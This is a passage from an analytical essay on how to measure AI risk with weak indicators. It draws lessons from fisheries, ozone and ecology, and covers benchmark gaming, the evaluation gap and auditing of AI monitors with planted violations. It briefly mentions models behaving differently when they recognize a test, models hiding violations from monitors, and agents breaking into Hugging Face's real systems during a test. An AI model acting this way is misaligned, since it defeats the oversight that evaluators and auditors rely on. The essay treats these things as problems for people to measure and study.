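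The best protection is to use several different kinds of indicator, so that one faulty reference can't discredit a correct warning. For hacking, these could include test scores, exercises on simulated networks and investigations of real break-ins. An agency should also track how many results its staff set aside as suspect, because a sudden rise may be the first sign of a real change. Even then, when indicators disagree, the agency may have to decide whether to act before it knows which one is wrong.

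### Baselines that move

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks of its early career as normal, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Their measurements could be accurate and still miss most of the decline, because it had happened before they began measuring.

Old records can correct this. *The history of ocean resources* (2005) used the logs of fishing schooners to estimate that the Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, held 1.26 million tonnes of cod in 1852. When the paper appeared, less than 50,000 tonnes remained, a fall of 96%. Scientific records that began when 100,000 tonnes were left would have shown a fall of only 50%. In Mexico's Gulf of California, researchers found that old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers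 realized that large species had ever been common.

Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, describe changes that followed from such research. In eastern Australia, for example, historical records showed that people had fished snapper heavily long before official assessments began, so modellers started their analysis at an earlier date. But Alleway and colleagues also note a lack of evidence about why baselines shift unnoticed, and say that the shift sometimes has little or no effect on how people perceive change.

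In AI, the baseline would shift if testers compared each model only with the one before it. If ten releases in a row each raised novices' success rate at a hacking task by three percentage points, each step could be too small to distinguish from noise, but together they would raise the rate from, say, 10% to 40%. This parallel is the loosest of the three because many people who follow AI have watched its whole recent history, so they are less likely to forget the past than to choose a convenient comparison.

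Testers can avoid the problem by also comparing every model with a fixed reference, such as the stored open-weight model suggested earlier, but they still have to choose an appropriate one. Alleway and colleagues warn against nostalgia for a pristine past that may never have existed, and nobody can restore the level of AI risk that existed before chatbots. The comparison shows how much has changed since the reference, and officials still have to judge how much change is acceptable.

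### When companies aim at the measure

Companies can change their behavior in response to being measured. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it didn't release. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Shivalika Singh and colleagues later identified 27 private variants that Meta had tried on the leaderboard before the launch.

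Choosing the best of many results can inflate a score even without tuning. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average.

The same pressure would apply to safety scores if regulators used them to approve releases. Suppose approval depends on how many of 200 published hacking requests a model refuses. A developer could train the model to refuse those 200, and it might still help anyone who worded the request differently. Keeping the test requests private makes this harder. But when the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can usually read the requests, so testers have to keep replacing them. Developers can also train for the general style of a test without seeing the requests.

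An independent auditor can look for gaming by comparing the targeted indicator with a measure the developer has less reason to optimize. If the refusal rate rises from 60% to 90%, but skilled attackers in an unannounced trial succeed almost as often as before, the higher score probably overstates the improvement. But regulators shouldn't assume that every improvement is fake, because they want developers to fix the real weaknesses that tests expose.

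### The evaluation gap

Even a score that hasn't been gamed can poorly predict what happens outside the test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, calls this an "evaluation gap". Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes it as saying that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The report also found that, for the vast majority of risks, systematic data remain limited on how common and severe AI's harms are, so overseers often have nothing to compare the scores with.

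Indicators can overstate or understate AI's effects in practice. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though models were doing well on programming tests. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents broke into the company's real systems during a test, a danger that a score for hacking ability couldn't reveal. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so good behavior in an evaluation doesn't guarantee good behavior in ordinary use.

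To narrow the gap, testers can use a model's score to predict how well it will do in a more realistic setting, then test that prediction. For example, they might predict that a model with a score of 80% will break into a defended practice network in 30% of attempts. They should stop treating the score as a measure of danger if the model succeeds in only 5%, and they have underestimated the danger if it succeeds in 60%. But these trials are expensive, and a practice network still lacks much of what determines whether real attacks succeed, such as distracted employees and owners who will pay a ransom.

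*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts problems into those that lack a scientific consensus, those that involve conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. The evaluation gap belongs mostly to the first group. An independent audit can confirm that a company ran a test properly, but not that the test predicts harm.

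### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public measurements mostly cover released models, but developers also have unreleased models and may use them in their own research. The 2026 safety report found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor emerging risks.

This missing information can distort a trend as well as hide the latest model. Suppose the ability of a company's best internal model doubles every four months. In January its best public model is two months behind, but the company starts holding models back for longer, and by the end of December the gap is eight months. The public models have made only six months of progress in a year, so their ability appears to double every eight months. If the company held models back because they were dangerous, public data would show a slowdown just as the danger inside the company grew.

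Requiring developers to run the same tests on internal models would help, as would having auditors work inside the company. METR worked inside Anthropic in this way in 2026, but outsiders still couldn't check its conclusions. Auditors also can't assess a model nobody has told them about.

Random inspection gives a company less opportunity to prepare. If a company does 20 large training runs a year and has inadequate security on five of them, inspectors who pick two runs at random have a 45% chance of finding at least one of the five. If they pick six, the chance is 87%. But inspectors need a complete list of runs, and the company supplies that list. They could compare it with records of chip use to look for missing runs, but they could easily miss a small run that produces a dangerous model.

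The revised Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) warns that developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee AI, including for safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify the results. If a company reports that its AI monitor found eight serious violations, that number means little unless someone knows how many the monitor missed.

An auditor can estimate the true number of violations by planting some and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 40 of 50 planted violations, its detection rate is 80%, so if it also finds eight real ones, the auditor can estimate that there were about ten. This estimate will be too low if real violations are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely if a model is trying to hide them.

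### Why a trend rarely identifies a cause

Even with accurate data on the whole AI ecosystem, officials would still be unsure what had caused a change. Norway restricted cod fishing in the Barents Sea in 1990, and the stock soon recovered. People generally credit the restrictions, but FRCC points out that natural conditions also played a major role. The fish grew faster and matured younger, which made the breeding stock seem to rebuild faster than it did.

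Ecologists try to separate such causes with a before-after-control-impact design. They measure a site that the action affects and a similar one that it doesn't, both before and after. The estimated effect is

(affected site after − before) − (control site after − before).

Suppose farms beside the trout river cut their use of fertilizer, and phosphorus falls from 0.12 to 0.07 milligrams per litre. In a neighbouring river, where farms changed nothing, it falls from 0.11 to 0.09 because the year was dry. Subtracting the second fall (0.02) from the first (0.05) gives an estimated reduction of 0.03 from the fertilizer cut, so the dry year accounts for two fifths of the improvement. Ecologists prefer several control sites and repeated measurements, because phosphorus levels in two rivers can diverge by chance.

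This design needs a control that the action doesn't affect, which is hard to find in AI. In the next example, developer A starts checking the identity of anyone who asks for hacking help, and developer B changes nothing.

| Attackers using the service | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Developer B | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Total | 200 | 190 | −10 |

Using B as the control gives an estimated effect of −40 − 30 = −70. But if the 30 extra attackers at B came from A, the checks reduced the total by only 10. Other countries aren't much better controls, because a new model often reaches many of them on the same day and attackers work across borders.

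A developer can create a control group by introducing a safeguard for a random half of its accounts first. If misuse then falls only in that half, the safeguard is the likely reason. But attackers with accounts in both halves would make the result less clear, and the trial would miss attackers who moved to another developer. A regulator could persuade several developers to introduce the safeguard on different dates and count attackers across all of them. With only a few large developers, one unusual month could still determine the result.

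It is also hard to tell which developer should act. An attacker might write a deceptive email with one company's model, write malware with another's and run the attack with an open-weight model. Each company would see only part of the attack, and a tally by developer would count one break-in three times. Incident forms that list every model involved would prevent this double counting, but wouldn't show which model the attack depended on. Identifying that model might not help if it was open-weight, because its developer can't recall it.

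### Whether weak indicators are better than none

Some critics would prefer no indicator to a weak one, because a number can make people more confident than the evidence justifies and lead them to make commitments that are hard to undo. Rising cod catch rates encouraged boat owners to borrow money for expensive vessels, and those loans made it harder to cut catches later. The FRCC's main advice was to fish lightly, since nobody could predict nature well enough to do anything else safely. The equivalent for AI is to keep wide safety margins whatever the latest scores are.

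The opposing view is that officials will make decisions anyway, and without indicators they will rely on theory, lobbying or the latest scandal. Before the ozone hole appeared in the data, the scientific consensus was that total ozone would fall by only about 1% per decade. Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge that plans to phase out the responsible chemicals had already begun, but they credit the discovery with persuading the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out. In all three environmental cases, scientists found the error with other measurements.

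Both views can be right, depending on whether people know how weak the indicator is. The agency in the earlier example can spend $2 million on emergency updates to avoid $20 million in losses, so it should act if the chance of attacks is above 10%. Suppose it puts the chance at 15% and would normally pay for the updates every year. It then buys a test that supposedly detects 80% of coming attacks, with false alarms in 10% of quiet years. When there is no alarm, the agency lowers its estimate to about 4% and skips the updates.

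If the test really detects only 20% of attacks, the true chance after no alarm is about 14%, and the agency should have acted. Its average yearly cost rises from $2 million to about $2.6 million, so it would have been better off without the test. The test would save money only if it detected more than about 43% of attacks. But an agency that knew the detection rate was 20% would keep paying for the updates whatever the result, and would lose only the price of the test.

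An agency should publish an indicator's known error rates next to its results and have someone independent check those rates, for example with planted cases. This is feasible for common kinds of misuse, but nobody can measure how often an indicator would miss a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so the absence of an alarm is a poor reason to relax precautions against one.
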